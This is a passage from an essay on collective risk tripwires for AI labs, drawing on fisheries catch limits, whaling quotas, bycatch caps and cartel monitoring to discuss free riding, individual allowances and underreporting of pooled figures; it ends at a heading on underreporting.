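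Altman is right about a lab's own models. If a lab's tests show that a model might escape its control, a rival's recklessness doesn't make the model any safer. But his principle doesn't cover cases where a lab's own models look acceptable and the field as a whole is moving too fast. Pachocki took both positions in the same month, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where needed, but that broader measures, including mandatory safety standards, were also required. Stanciuc notes that when Pachocki proposed common limits in November, Altman quickly supported him.

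A collective rule can be added to each lab's own, so that a lab has to stop if either its own figure or the pooled one passes its limit. This can only lead to more stoppages, as long as no lab treats a low pooled figure as permission to relax its own limit, which the members could explicitly forbid. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) takes a similar approach to labs and governments. It calls on labs to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties can verify, and says that this would not replace government action.

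Single-lab limits would also reduce the free riding. Suppose the threshold is 70 units, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and each of the five labs has an enforceable limit of 10 units. The total can't exceed 50, so the chance of a crossing stays near 2%, about where the labs as a group would want it. If a sixth lab joins with the same limit, the chance can rise to 16%, and with a seventh it can reach 50%, even though every lab stays within its limit. All seven would have to cut their limits to about 7 units to bring the chance back to 2%.

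## What fisheries with shared catch limits show

Fisheries have a much longer record with shared triggers than AI labs do. Many have a total allowable catch, which is the most that all boats together may take in a season. Reaching it stops every boat, so it is a collective tripwire on their combined catch, and boats usually race to catch as much as they can before the limit is reached.

Suppose 50 boats share a limit of 1,000 tons and each catches one ton a day. The season lasts 20 days, and each boat catches 20 tons. If one owner buys a faster boat that catches two tons a day, the season ends slightly sooner. That owner catches 39 tons, while each of the others loses less than half a ton. If all 50 owners buy faster boats, the season lasts 10 days and each catches 20 tons again, but they have all paid for new boats.

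### The race for Alaska halibut

Alaska's Pacific halibut season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980, Kotlarov (2018) reports in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing each other for two or three days a year. The cause was growth in the fleet's fishing power, not tighter limits. Commercial landings more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, but fishing power grew even faster because almost anyone with a boat could join after buying some line and hooks.

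The closures kept the halibut catch fairly close to the limit. In the years before 1995, boats exceeded it by up to 7.6% in some areas. They exceeded the limit for sablefish, which they catch with similar gear, by up to 27%. A fleet that can land a year's catch in 48 hours is hard to stop at the right moment. The race was also dangerous, because crews couldn't wait for good weather. They had little time to recover their gear, and lost and abandoned gear killed an estimated 1.8 million pounds of halibut a year.

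Labs approaching a shared threshold might rush in the same way, starting large training runs early so that crossing the threshold couldn't stop them. The indicator would then rise fastest just before the threshold, when late reporting does the most damage.

### The blue whale unit

After the Second World War, whaling fleets from several countries shared one Antarctic catch limit that covered several species. They counted their catch in blue whale units, each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Whaling companies had devised the unit in the 1930s to limit whale oil production, so the ratios roughly followed how much oil each species yields.

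The first limit was 16,000 units, about two-thirds of the average prewar catch (Gambell, 1993, *International Management of Whales and Whaling*). It was largely a guess. Holt writes in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* that the three scientists behind it didn't know how large the whale stocks were. Holt later advised the International Whaling Commission, which a 1946 treaty created to manage the limit.

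The treaty barred the Commission from dividing the limit among countries or ships. The expeditions reported their catches every week to a bureau in Norway, which forecast when the fleet would reach the limit and set the closing date. The Committee for Whaling Statistics describes the 1958–59 season, when the limit was 15,000 units, in *International Whaling Statistics XLIV* (1960). The expeditions reported daily once the total reached about 13,500. By March 11, the fleet had taken 14,307 units, and the next day the Committee told every expedition to stop at midnight on March 16. The final count was 15,301, which was 2% over the limit, or about a day and a half of whaling at the pace of the final days.

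Over 12 seasons, the errors almost canceled out. The reported catch was 186,275 units against a combined limit of 186,000, an excess of 0.15%. The system worked well at stopping the fleet at a chosen number, according to these reports, although the Soviet Union falsified some of its figures.

Its effect on behavior was much worse. Each expedition tried to catch as many whales as it could before the closing date, and people called the result the "Whaling Olympics."

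| Season | Limit (units) | Reported catch (units) | Catcher boats | Days of whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–48 | 16,000 | 16,364 | 162 | 115 |
| 1951–52 | 16,000 | 16,008 | 263 | 64 |
| 1955–56 | 15,000 | 14,874 | 257 | 58 |
| 1958–59 | 15,000 | 15,301 | 235 | 69 |
| 1961–62 | None | 15,253 | 261 | 117 |
| 1964–65 | 8,000 | 6,986 | 172 | 117 |

Between 1947–48 and 1955–56, the combined engine power of the catcher boats more than doubled and the length of the season halved, while the catch fell slightly. The season was shorter partly because it opened later, but in 1956 it also had to close on March 4, although the rules allowed whaling until April 7. The season lengthened slightly, to 69 days, after most of the companies agreed to limit the number of catcher boats.

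The pooled unit also hid a sharp fall in the blue whale catch. From 1947–48 to 1958–59, the total fell by only 6%, but the number of blue whales in it fell from 6,862 to 1,191. The fleets made up the difference mostly with fin whales. Labs could face the same problem if they combined different kinds of incident into one score. If one serious incident counted as much as ten minor ones, serious incidents could become far more common without changing the total, as long as minor ones fell enough to offset them.

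Small limits were harder to enforce than large ones. In 1949, the Commission allowed the fleets to take 1,250 humpbacks a season, and the Committee for Whaling Statistics had to choose the closing date. The fleets took 2,117 in 13 days in the first season and 1,630 in seven days in the second. From 1953–54, the Commission fixed the humpback season at four days, but over the next nine seasons the catch still varied from 309 to 2,394. When a fleet can use up a limit within days, neither a forecast closing date nor a fixed season controls the total very well.

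### National shares for whalers

In 1958, Britain suggested that the five whaling countries divide the limit among themselves, outside the Commission. The talks stalled, and Norway and the Netherlands left the Commission in 1959. From the 1959–60 season, the countries limited their own fleets, and for two seasons after that there was no common limit.

The race slowed immediately. The season lasted 102 days in 1959–60, up from 69 the year before, although the number of factory ships, which processed the whales, hadn't changed. About ten of the extra days came from an earlier opening date. The rest came because whaling continued until April 7, when the season would have ended anyway.

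Countries that set their own shares tend to be generous to themselves. The national limits for 1961–62 in the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics L* (1963) add up to 17,780 units, about 19% more than the last common limit. In 1962, the five countries finally agreed to divide a common total by percentage. The *Arrangements for the Regulation of Antarctic Pelagic Whaling* gave Japan 33%, Norway 32%, the Soviet Union 20%, Britain 9% and the Netherlands 6%.

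By then, whales were too scarce for the shares to matter much. The Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LVI* (1965) shows that the fleets took only 11,306 of the 15,000 units allowed in 1962–63, and Holt reports that only Japan reached its share. In 1963, the Commission's scientific advisers estimated that fin whales, the main catch, could sustain about 2,500 units a year, but the Commission set the next limit at 10,000. Dividing the total had ended the race, but the total was still several times too high.

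### Caps on unwanted catch

The closest parallel to a threshold on an AI risk indicator is a bycatch cap, which limits the animals, such as turtles, that fishers catch by accident. Bycatch, like an AI incident, is a harmful side effect of profitable work, whereas an ordinary catch limit restricts the catch that fishers want.

Hawaii's swordfish fishery had one of the strictest bycatch caps. A court order to protect sea turtles had closed the fishery in 2001. When it reopened in 2004, the boats together could hook or entangle at most 17 loggerhead and 16 leatherback turtles a year, including those they released alive. Reaching either number closed the fishery for the rest of the year. Every boat had to carry an observer, so the count didn't depend on what crews chose to report. The loggerhead cap closed the fishery in March 2006 and March 2019, and the leatherback cap closed it in November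 2011.

When the numbers are this small, chance has a large effect. If a fleet hooked an average of 12 loggerheads a year, and each was an independent accident, it would still hook 17 or more in about one year in ten. A skipper who took every precaution could lose most of a season because other boats hooked a few turtles.

Much of the protection probably came from rules about equipment. From 2004, boats had to use rounder hooks, which turtles are less likely to swallow, and fish instead of squid as bait. Eric Gilman and colleagues reported in 2007 that boats were catching 90% fewer loggerheads and 83% fewer leatherbacks for the same amount of fishing. In 2020, regulators dropped the fleet's loggerhead cap and limited each trip to five loggerheads and two leatherbacks. They kept a fleet-wide cap of 16 leatherbacks as a backstop.

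The earlier closure also showed the risk of restricting only some of those who cause the harm. While Hawaii's boats were idle, Americans bought more swordfish from foreign fleets, many of which caught more turtles per ton of fish. Economists led by Gordon Rausser estimated in 2009 that the closure had increased the number of turtles caught overall. Stopping only careful labs could backfire in the same way if their customers switched to careless ones.

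### Sharing information without sharing out the cap

Some Alaskan boats fish for halibut, but trawlers that fish for cod, pollock or flatfish catch it as bycatch and may not keep it. If the trawlers' combined halibut bycatch exceeds a shared cap, their fishery can close. Joshua Abbott and James Wilen analyzed shared caps like this in 2009. A skipper can avoid halibut by moving to other grounds or fishing more slowly, but he bears the whole cost, while the whole fleet shares the benefit of a longer season. Their model therefore predicts too much bycatch and an early closure, before the fleet has taken its full target catch.

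The fleet had tried to solve this problem voluntarily. A private company, Sea State, collected observers' data from boats in the Bering Sea and told the skippers where bycatch was high. In a second paper, from 2010, Abbott and Wilen examined whether this changed where flatfish trawlers fished. Their analysis suggests that information was a poor substitute for an individual incentive. A map of halibut hot spots helps skippers who want to avoid halibut, but it doesn't give skippers a reason to leave one that is also full of flatfish.

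In 2008, regulators let these trawlers form cooperatives, each with its own allowance of flatfish and of halibut bycatch. Abbott, Alan Haynie and Matthew Reimer found in 2015 that the boats then moved away from grounds with many halibut and fished less at night, when halibut bycatch is higher. They could have done much of this earlier, but they had little incentive to under the shared cap, which made bycatch look harder to avoid than it was.

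Like fishing fleets, labs may have ways to avoid incidents that they aren't using. If five labs share a cap on incidents, each may report that incidents are unavoidable at its current pace. Those reports would be weak evidence of what each lab could avoid if it were held responsible for its own incidents.

### What individual shares changed

The halibut fleet switched in 1995 to individual quotas, a type of scheme economists call catch shares. Each quota holder owns a percentage of the total allowable catch and can sell it, with some restrictions, or fish it at any time in a long season. The total limit still applies, but nobody can use up anyone else's share.

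| | Before individual quotas | After |
|---|---|---|
| Halibut season | 2 to 3 days in the late 1980s | 145 days on average |
| Halibut catch against the limit | Up to 7.6% over in some areas | 6% under on average |
| Sablefish catch against the limit | Up to 27% over in some areas | 17% under on average |
| Halibut killed by lost gear | 1.8 million pounds a year | 0.18 million pounds a year |

The official season has been even longer than the average suggests. It ran from March until November in the first years, according to Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*. In 2026, it opened on March 26. PolicyRisk's *Alaska Sablefish Season Syncs with Halibut to Save Fish* gives December 7 as the closing date for sablefish, whose season regulators match to the halibut season. Deaths at sea fell significantly in the six years after the change.

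Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) found the same pattern more widely in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*. They compared 39 US fisheries that had adopted catch shares with similar ones that hadn't, and concluded that the shares lengthened fishing seasons. Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017) quotes Smith as calling this the first "broad systematic evidence" of such an effect. There were exceptions, as fishers who caught several species sometimes hurried to catch the minor ones so that they could take their time over the valuable ones.

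Whether catch shares also save fish is less certain. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) studied 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its highest catch so far. By 2003, about 27% of all fisheries had collapsed, and the rate was about half as high among those with catch shares. In the paper's simplest analysis, catch shares lowered the probability of collapse by 13.7 percentage points.

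That comparison could mislead, because countries may have introduced catch shares mainly in fisheries that were already healthy. Costello and colleagues therefore matched fisheries by ecosystem or type of fish, which reduced the difference to about 7 points. Each further year with catch shares lowered the rate by about half a point, enough to offset the rising trend elsewhere. They also compared the same fisheries before and after the change and found even larger benefits. They estimate that if every fishery had switched in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

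These checks make it unlikely that selection explains the whole effect, but they can't separate the effect of catch shares from that of the better monitoring or stricter limits on the total catch that governments often introduced with them. Catch is also a poor measure of how many fish are left, since a fishery that cuts its catch to let a stock recover can look as though it has collapsed. Timothy Essington found in 2010 that catch shares in North America made ecological measures steadier from year to year but didn't consistently improve their average levels. In Alaska, the amount of halibut in the sea was near a historic low in 2017, after 22 years of individual quotas.

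Supporters argue that shares give owners a reason to protect the stock, because a share is worth more when the fishery thrives. But Holt cites the mathematician Colin Clark, who showed that when a species grows more slowly than money in other investments, its owners can earn more by using it up and investing the profits. Whales were the classic example. Costello and colleagues accept the logic but think such cases are rare.

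### Who gets the shares

Dividing a limit creates winners and losers. Alaska gave halibut quota free to owners and leaseholders of boats that had landed fish between 1988 and 1990. Because people expected the allocation to depend on past catches, some fished at a loss in the preceding years to build a record, so the plan to end the race to fish made it worse for a while. Labs that expected to receive allowances in proportion to their past computing power would have a similar reason to expand before the count began.

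Ownership then became more concentrated. According to *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*, the number of people who held halibut quota fell from 4,829 at the start to 2,772 by 2010, and the number of boats fell from 2,057 to 1,090. Some of this was intended, because the fleet had far more boats than it needed. But crews lost jobs, some remote villages lost much of their fishing, and newcomers had to buy quota that the first owners had received for free. By 2016, hired skippers landed over 37% of the halibut caught by boats that deliver their fish to processors, although the program's designers had wanted owners to fish for themselves.

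Concentration of allowances would be a bigger problem among AI labs than among fishing boats. Two halibut boats that merge their quotas catch about as many fish as before, but if the strongest lab bought the allowances of two weaker ones, it could put three labs' worth of computing power into a single model, which might be more dangerous than three ordinary models. A scheme with tradable allowances would need to limit how much each lab could hold, as Alaska does for each quota holder.

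### Risk pools

Individual shares work poorly when the harm is rare. In 2011, trawlers on the US West Coast received individual quotas for both the fish they wanted and bycatch. The whole fleet's quota for yelloweye rockfish, a slow-growing species that regulators were trying to rebuild, was only about 0.6 metric tons. Each boat's share was so small that one unlucky haul could exceed it, and the boat then had to stop fishing until it found more quota.

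Some fishers responded by forming risk pools, in which members combine their bycatch quotas and cover each other's accidents. Daniel Holland and Jason Jannot analyzed these pools in 2012 as a form of insurance. Like any insurance, the pools can attract members with unusually high risks and make members less careful.

Suppose 20 boats each hold quota for 10 kg, and each has a 2% chance per season of an accident that catches 100 kg. A boat fishing alone has a 2% chance of having to stop. If the boats pool their quota, they can cover two accidents, and the chance of three or more is only 0.7%. But if this protection makes them careless and each boat's chance of an accident doubles to 4%, the chance of exceeding the pooled quota rises to 4.4%, which leaves every member worse off than a careful boat fishing alone.

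Risk pools therefore require members to avoid risky areas, share information about where bycatch is high, and accept restrictions if they cause too much of it. A pool can also turn away or expel careless fishers, which a cap on a whole fleet does not allow. Members also know that any quota they waste is their own.

### What labs could borrow

In these fisheries, a pooled limit usually kept the total catch close to the limit if somebody counted reliably and closed the season on time. Catch shares, trip limits and equipment rules changed how individual crews fished, whereas the pooled limit gave them little reason to change. This supports giving each lab its own allowance beneath the pooled trigger.

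Individual allowances would suit some indicators better than others. Computing power resembles halibut, because labs use it in large and fairly predictable amounts, so each lab can plan to stay within its allowance. Serious incidents are more like turtles, because they are rare enough for chance to strongly affect each lab's count. Suppose five labs average one serious incident each per quarter. Chance alone would push their combined total above a shared trigger of ten in about 1.4% of quarters. If each lab instead had an allowance of two, at least one lab would exceed its allowance by chance in about 34% of quarters. For incidents, a group of labs with conditions on membership and required safety practices makes more sense than strict individual allowances.

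Fisheries are an imperfect guide to AI tripwires because AI risk, unlike a catch, can't be measured directly. An inspector can weigh halibut on a dock, and even whalers, who counted very different animals in the same unit, could agree on how many they had killed. Labs can count chip-hours or incidents, but the relationship between those counts and danger changes as models improve.

Only one boat can catch a given fish, whereas AI discoveries spread between labs through publications, leaks and employees who change jobs. If one of five labs finds a training method that doubles what a chip can achieve, the other four may soon have it too. All five could then stay within their allowances while the danger from each grew.

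A fishery's catch count resets to zero each season, and fish can breed while the boats are in port. Incident counts and computing budgets can also reset each quarter, but a pause won't bring a capability score back below its threshold, because labs keep the capabilities they have reached. A pause can still give people time to build better safeguards.

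## What cartels show about policing a shared limit

Labs might have to police a shared limit themselves, as cartels do, whereas a fishery has a regulator that counts the catch and closes the season. Cartel members agree to sell less than they could, which raises the price for all of them, but each could earn more by secretly selling extra at a discount. Most modern cartels are illegal, so members can't sue one who cheats, and they often have to infer cheating from imperfect signals such as a fall in the market price.

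Cartels have one large advantage over labs, because restraint pays their members directly in higher prices, while much of the benefit of a lab's restraint would go to other people. On the other hand, labs with a lawful scheme could use contracts, inspectors and published figures, which a secret cartel can't. (Whether competition law would let labs pause together is a separate question.)

Levenstein and Suslow, in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, list three problems that cartels face: agreeing on terms, enforcing them and keeping new competitors out. Enforcement is the problem most like policing a tripwire.

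### A trigger price

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how firms could enforce a limit using only a pooled signal. In the model, firms sell identical goods, and each knows its own output but not its rivals'. They all see the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand that nobody observes. When the price falls, the firms can't tell from the price alone whether a rival has cheated or demand has fallen.

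The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays at or above it, each firm produces only its restricted share. Once the price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods as if there were no cartel, whatever the price does in the meantime. To an outsider, this looks like a price war. The firms then go back to restricted output.

Let G be the extra profit a firm makes by cheating for one week, q the chance of triggering a war if everyone complies, q' the chance if the firm cheats, and L what a war costs the firm. The firm complies if

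G ≤ (q' - q) × L.

The five labs deciding whether to do more risky work faced the same comparison, but here the firms can choose L by choosing how long wars last. If a war lasts N weeks and costs a firm D in profit each week, and the firm cares almost as much about later profits as about present ones, then

L = N × D / (1 + N × q).

The denominator makes L smaller than N × D because even a cartel whose members all comply spends some of its time at war.

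Green and Porter give an example in which the weekly chance of a war is 2.5% and a war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. If each firm earns $100,000 a week while the cartel holds and $20,000 a week during a war, a war costs each firm 10 × $80,000 / 1.25 = $640,000. If cheating raises the weekly chance of a war from 2.5% to 7.5%, the expected cost of cheating is 5% of $640,000, or $32,000. A firm that could gain $30,000 by cheating would therefore comply.

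| Length of a war | Share of weeks at war | Average weekly profit | Largest weekly gain from cheating that it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 11% | $91,000 | $18,000 |
| 10 weeks | 20% | $84,000 | $32,000 |
| 20 weeks | 33% | $73,000 | $53,000 |

A five-week price war wouldn't deter this firm from cheating, and a twenty-week one would waste profit. The firms can also restrict output slightly less in normal weeks, which lowers their profit in those weeks but reduces the temptation to cheat, so they need fewer or shorter price wars. Labs could make a similar trade by agreeing to a milder restraint that is easier to keep.

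In the model, no firm ever cheats, so every price war starts because demand was weak. The firms know this but have to fight anyway. If they forgave a low price whenever they believed everyone had complied, cheating would carry no risk and they would all start doing it. Labs would face the same problem after a threshold crossing caused by bad luck, since excusing it would weaken the deterrent.

A price war, however, enforces itself, because once a firm's rivals are competing, its own best choice is to compete too. With a stoppage, a lab whose rivals have all stopped may have more to gain than ever by continuing. Copying the cartel exactly would mean responding to a crossed threshold with an unrestrained race, which would increase the danger, so labs would need some other way to enforce a stoppage.

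### The Joint Executive Committee

Green and Porter thought that the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fit their model well. A cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, set rates and market shares for railroads carrying grain and other freight from Chicago to the East Coast. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, note that the cartel was legal because it predated federal railroad regulation (1887) and the first federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act (1890). The cartel had three members at first and later as many as five.

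In an MIT lecture, Ellison (2022) explains that the cartel's manager, Albert Fink, had people count the grain cars leaving Chicago. The counts showed how much each railroad carried but not whether it was giving customers secret discounts. Inspectors who could count a lab's chips but not see how the chips were used would have a similar blind spot.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the railroads had switched between cooperation and price wars, using 328 weeks of data on rates and shipments from January 1880 to April 1886. To separate price wars from ordinary changes in demand, he used the fact that ice closed the Great Lakes to ships every winter, which sent more grain to the railroads. A model in which the railroads had two ways of setting rates fit the data clearly better than one in which they always set rates the same way.

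By Porter's dating of the price wars, rates were about 72% higher during cooperation, averaging 28 cents per 100 pounds against 16 cents during wars. In the first war, the official rate fell from 35 to 16 cents in a single week, which is hard to explain by a change in costs. But it isn't certain which weeks were wars, since newspaper reports imply 125 weeks of war and Porter's estimates imply 82. With the newspapers' dates, rates were only about 46% higher during cooperation. Porter's difference is probably larger in part because his method uses low rates to help identify wars.

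A cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming could also switch between two ways of setting rates, so that pattern doesn't prove the cartel used a trigger. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore looked at how long the price wars lasted and what came before them. If the railroads were cooperating one week, they had about a 97% chance of still cooperating the next, while a price war had about a 7% chance of ending from one week to the next. With those probabilities, cooperation would last almost nine months on average and a price war a little over three.

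Ellison and Porter disagree about how much the cartel raised prices. Porter estimated that a 1% increase in rates reduced shipments by only 0.8%, which is puzzling because a cartel that lost so few shipments by raising rates should have raised them further. Ellison accounted for the tendency of high demand in one week to continue into the next, and estimated a reduction of 1.8%. Ellison (2022), in *Dynamic Competition*, compares the pricing implied by each estimate on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the full monopoly price). If price wars brought rates down to cost, the cooperating railroads were at about 0.34 by Porter's estimate, which is roughly what a few firms would charge without any agreement, and 0.85 by Ellison's, which is close to the monopoly price.

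The evidence on what started the price wars is weaker. Ellison found that they were somewhat more likely after one railroad had an unusually large market share or after total demand changed unexpectedly. These effects were only marginally significant, and the data include just 8 to 11 wars, probably too few to measure them precisely. The effects were also too small to deter cheating. According to Ellison, a railroad could have gained about 10% in market share by cheating while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points.

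Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, or he may have used a better trigger that doesn't appear in the data. Ellison also found signs that some railroads did give secret discounts, which supports the view that the trigger was too weak. He concludes that the history provides "some support" for Green and Porter's theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh later found that unexpected changes in New York grain prices set off the wars, while unusual market shares did not. If they are right, the railroads repeatedly punished each other for events that none of them had caused, as the theory predicts.

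Frequent wars weren't inevitable. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares the railroads with the express companies, whose own cartel had no breakdowns in the same period. The paper attributes the difference to debt, since the railroads owed heavily and the express companies were creditors. A comparison of two cartels is suggestive at best, but a firm with debts to pay plausibly cares more about this month's revenue than about keeping an agreement alive.

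### Reporting sales to rivals

Later cartels relied less on pooled signals and asked each member for its own sales figures. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes several, including one in lysine, an additive for animal feed. The five main producers agreed on a sales quota for each company, such as 73,500 tons in 1992 for Ajinomoto of Japan and 6,000 for Cheil of South Korea. Every month, each company reported its sales to Kanji Mimoto, an Ajinomoto employee, who compiled a scorecard for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs.

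The producers of citric acid, used mainly in food and drinks, had a similar cartel from 1991 to 1995. They based their quotas on each company's average sales over the previous three years. The companies reported monthly to an executive at one member, Hoffmann-La Roche, and independent Swiss auditors checked the figures. In November 1991, the cartel decided that Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and Haarmann & Reimer seems to have done so. Production stayed very close to the plan.

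In the vitamins cartel, producers compared their market shares with their quotas every quarter and adjusted their sales to match. Some compensated each other for deviations.

These arrangements punish the firm that exceeds its quota and compensate the others, whereas a price war hurts everyone. In an earlier paper, *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz studied markets where firms can see each other's sales but not each other's prices, and concluded that punishing all the firms equally could not sustain any collusion.

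In a market with two firms, a firm that secretly cuts its price a little will more often sell an unusually large share and less often an unusually small one. If the firms start a price war whenever sales are lopsided in either direction, the price cut makes a war hardly any more likely. Having the firm above its quota pay the one below it avoids this problem, because the firm that cuts its price is more likely to have to pay.

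The result depends on a firm taking its extra sales from its rivals. A lab that does more risky work doesn't necessarily cause another lab to do less, so the pooled total would still rise and a joint punishment could deter the extra work. But if labs agreed on shares of a fixed supply of chips, a joint punishment would have the same weakness as in the two-firm market.

### Why a firm might report truthfully

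A firm that has to pay for every ton it reports has a reason to hide some. Cheil admitted giving the other lysine producers misleading figures. Ajinomoto, which compiled the scorecard, falsified its own entry by hiding 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and an internal memo included the instruction to "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." In the citric acid cartel, Hoffmann-La Roche added its figure after seeing everyone else's, which would have made it easier to choose a convenient number.

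Even so, reports in several cartels seem to have been mostly accurate. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, compared the figures exchanged in a carbonless paper cartel with actual sales and found that they matched.

Harrington and Skrzypacz explain how this could happen without auditors. In their model, each firm pays the others a fixed amount for every ton it reports selling. Suppose there are five firms, and each pays $100 a ton, split equally among the other four. A firm that takes one ton of sales from a rival then pays $100 instead of receiving $25, so the sale costs it $125. This takes away the reason to undercut the others, provided the firm reports the sale.

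The pooled total then gives firms a reason to report truthfully. Customers need about the same amount of lysine whatever it costs, so honest reports should add up to a fairly predictable figure. The lower the reported total, the more likely the cartel is to collapse. Suppose hiding a ton saves a firm $100 but raises the chance of collapse by 0.002 percentage points. If the cartel's survival is worth $10 million to the firm, hiding the ton costs it $200 in expected future profit, so it reports the ton. If survival is worth only $4 million, the expected cost is $80, and the firm hides the ton. In the model, collapse is also likely if the total is impossibly high, so firms don't gain by reporting too much.

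This works only if demand is steady. In a simple version of the model with n firms, the condition is

average demand / (maximum demand - average demand) > n - 1.

With five firms and average demand of 10,000 tons a month, demand must never exceed 12,500. If it varied more, honest firms would often report low totals, and the cartel would collapse too often to be worth protecting. Harrington and Skrzypacz acknowledge having little evidence that cartel members discussed when a low total would end the agreement, so they assume that members understood this without saying it.

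A collective tripwire gives labs the opposite incentive, because underreporting lowers the total and makes a crossing less likely, whereas in the model a lower total makes punishment more likely. Labs could in theory also treat a suspiciously low total as a warning, but they would need to know what total to expect from honest reports, which is hard for rare incidents. If five labs together averaged five serious incidents a quarter, the condition above would require them never to have more than six, yet chance alone would produce seven or more in about one quarter in four. Chip-hours are more predictable, so an implausibly low total would be easier to spot.

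### AC-Treuhand

Some cartels hired an outsider to keep their records. The best known was AC-Treuhand, a consulting firm in Zurich. For a cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, it organized meetings, collected and audited the producers' sales figures, and calculated how far each had deviated from its agreed share. It kept the original cartel agreement in its safe and reimbursed attendees' travel costs so that the trips would not appear in their companies' accounts.

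The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000 in 2003 for its part in that cartel. In 2009, it fined the firm €348,000 for providing similar services to producers of heat stabilizers, which protect plastics during manufacturing. AC-Treuhand argued that it couldn't have broken the cartel rules because it didn't sell any of these products. The EU's highest court rejected that argument in 2015.

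Cartels show that close rivals will give sensitive data to a third party if they trust it to keep their secrets. *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game* gives a theoretical reason to hire such a third party. In its model, the firms observe too little to sustain collusion by themselves, but they can sustain it by paying a self-interested monitor, if the monitor charges little enough. The monitor also does best when the firms collude, so it wants the cartel to last, as the members do. But a monitor that depended on fees from AI labs might want to keep the labs happy, which could make it reluctant to report that the shared threshold had been crossed.

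### When less information helps

Several cartels deliberately limited what their members learned about each other. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how Italian sellers of isostatic graphite passed a calculator around the table. Each company entered its own sales, and the group saw only the total, much as labs would with a secure sum. Producers of copper plumbing tubes originally shared a spreadsheet of each company's deliveries, but from 1998 they sent their figures to a statistical bureau, which returned only totals. Each company could then work out its own market share but not anyone else's.

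This can happen because more information, though it should make cheating easier to detect, can also make it more profitable. Suppose two sellers bring carts to a park, one with ice cream and the other with umbrellas. If neither knows what the weather will be, each has the market to itself about half the time. If both hear a reliable forecast of sunshine, both bring ice cream and share a smaller profit.

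Sugaya and Wolitzky apply this to cartels whose members agree to stay out of each other's home markets. Suppose invading a rival's market would earn a firm 10 when demand there is high and 2 when it is low, and the punishment would cost it 7. If high and low demand are equally likely, a firm that doesn't know which it faces expects to gain only 6, so it stays out. If it could tell from detailed sales figures when demand was high, it would invade then. Labs could face a similar problem. If a lab knew exactly when its rivals had paused their largest training runs, it would know when it would gain most by breaking the agreement.

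The argument assumes that firms can easily see a rival enter their home market, so they lose little by sharing less data. Labs would lose more, because a lab that broke a limit on training or research could often hide it. The evidence from real cartels is also weak. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals divided up markets in this way, compared with ten of 20 others, and Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the difference isn't statistically significant. Cartels may have used totals simply because companies were more willing to report their sales when rivals couldn't see them.

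Some cartels avoided the choice by letting an outsider see every member's data. In the plasterboard cartel, an independent consultant collected each producer's figure in confidence and sent back only the total. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, intermediaries in the plasterboard, vitamins and citric acid cartels also audited members directly.

### How long cartels last

In a 2006 survey of the research, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for more than a decade. Cheating ended some cartels, but new competitors and changing economic conditions were bigger problems. Price wars often began when members were bargaining over how to adjust their agreement, and cartels that could adjust easily tended to last longer.

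This is a warning for labs, whose industry changes much faster than the market for citric acid. A lab that has just overtaken its rivals will probably want to renegotiate a limit it accepted when it was behind. A new lab outside the scheme could also cause it to fail, even if no member cheats.

In 2011, Levenstein and Suslow studied international cartels that competition authorities had prosecuted. Cartels with a compensation scheme, such as the purchases in lysine, were less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities. Some may have retaliated because they were already failing, so the study doesn't prove that retaliation destroys cartels, but it suggests that price wars are a poor way to hold one together.

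Most of this evidence comes from cartels that were caught, and they may not be typical. Harrington (2004) notes in *Detecting Cartels* that some cartels are discovered because someone observes their members communicating or an insider comes forward. Firms that coordinate without meetings or paperwork are much harder to find. The apparent shift from pooled signals to individual reports may therefore partly reflect which cartels leave evidence. Reporting also wasn't entirely new. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, members reported their output every month. A country paid $4 into a common fund for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it.

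The bias also distorts estimates of how long cartels last. Suppose half of all cartels would last one year and half would last ten, and the authorities have a 10% chance each year of catching each surviving cartel. They would catch 10% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones, so about 87% of known cartels would be long ones. But getting caught also ends a cartel early, so the recorded lifetimes could be too long or too short.

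Legal cartels avoid part of this problem. The Joint Executive Committee operated openly, so its records could survive without it being caught. But one cartel with about ten price wars is too little evidence to establish how well a pooled trigger works.

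## Underreporting and how to deter it

A lab can keep the pooled figure down by cutting back on risky work or by reporting less of it, and reporting less is usually easier. The lab rarely has to lie outright, because almost every indicator leaves it some choice about what to measure and when.

### Lowering the figure without lying

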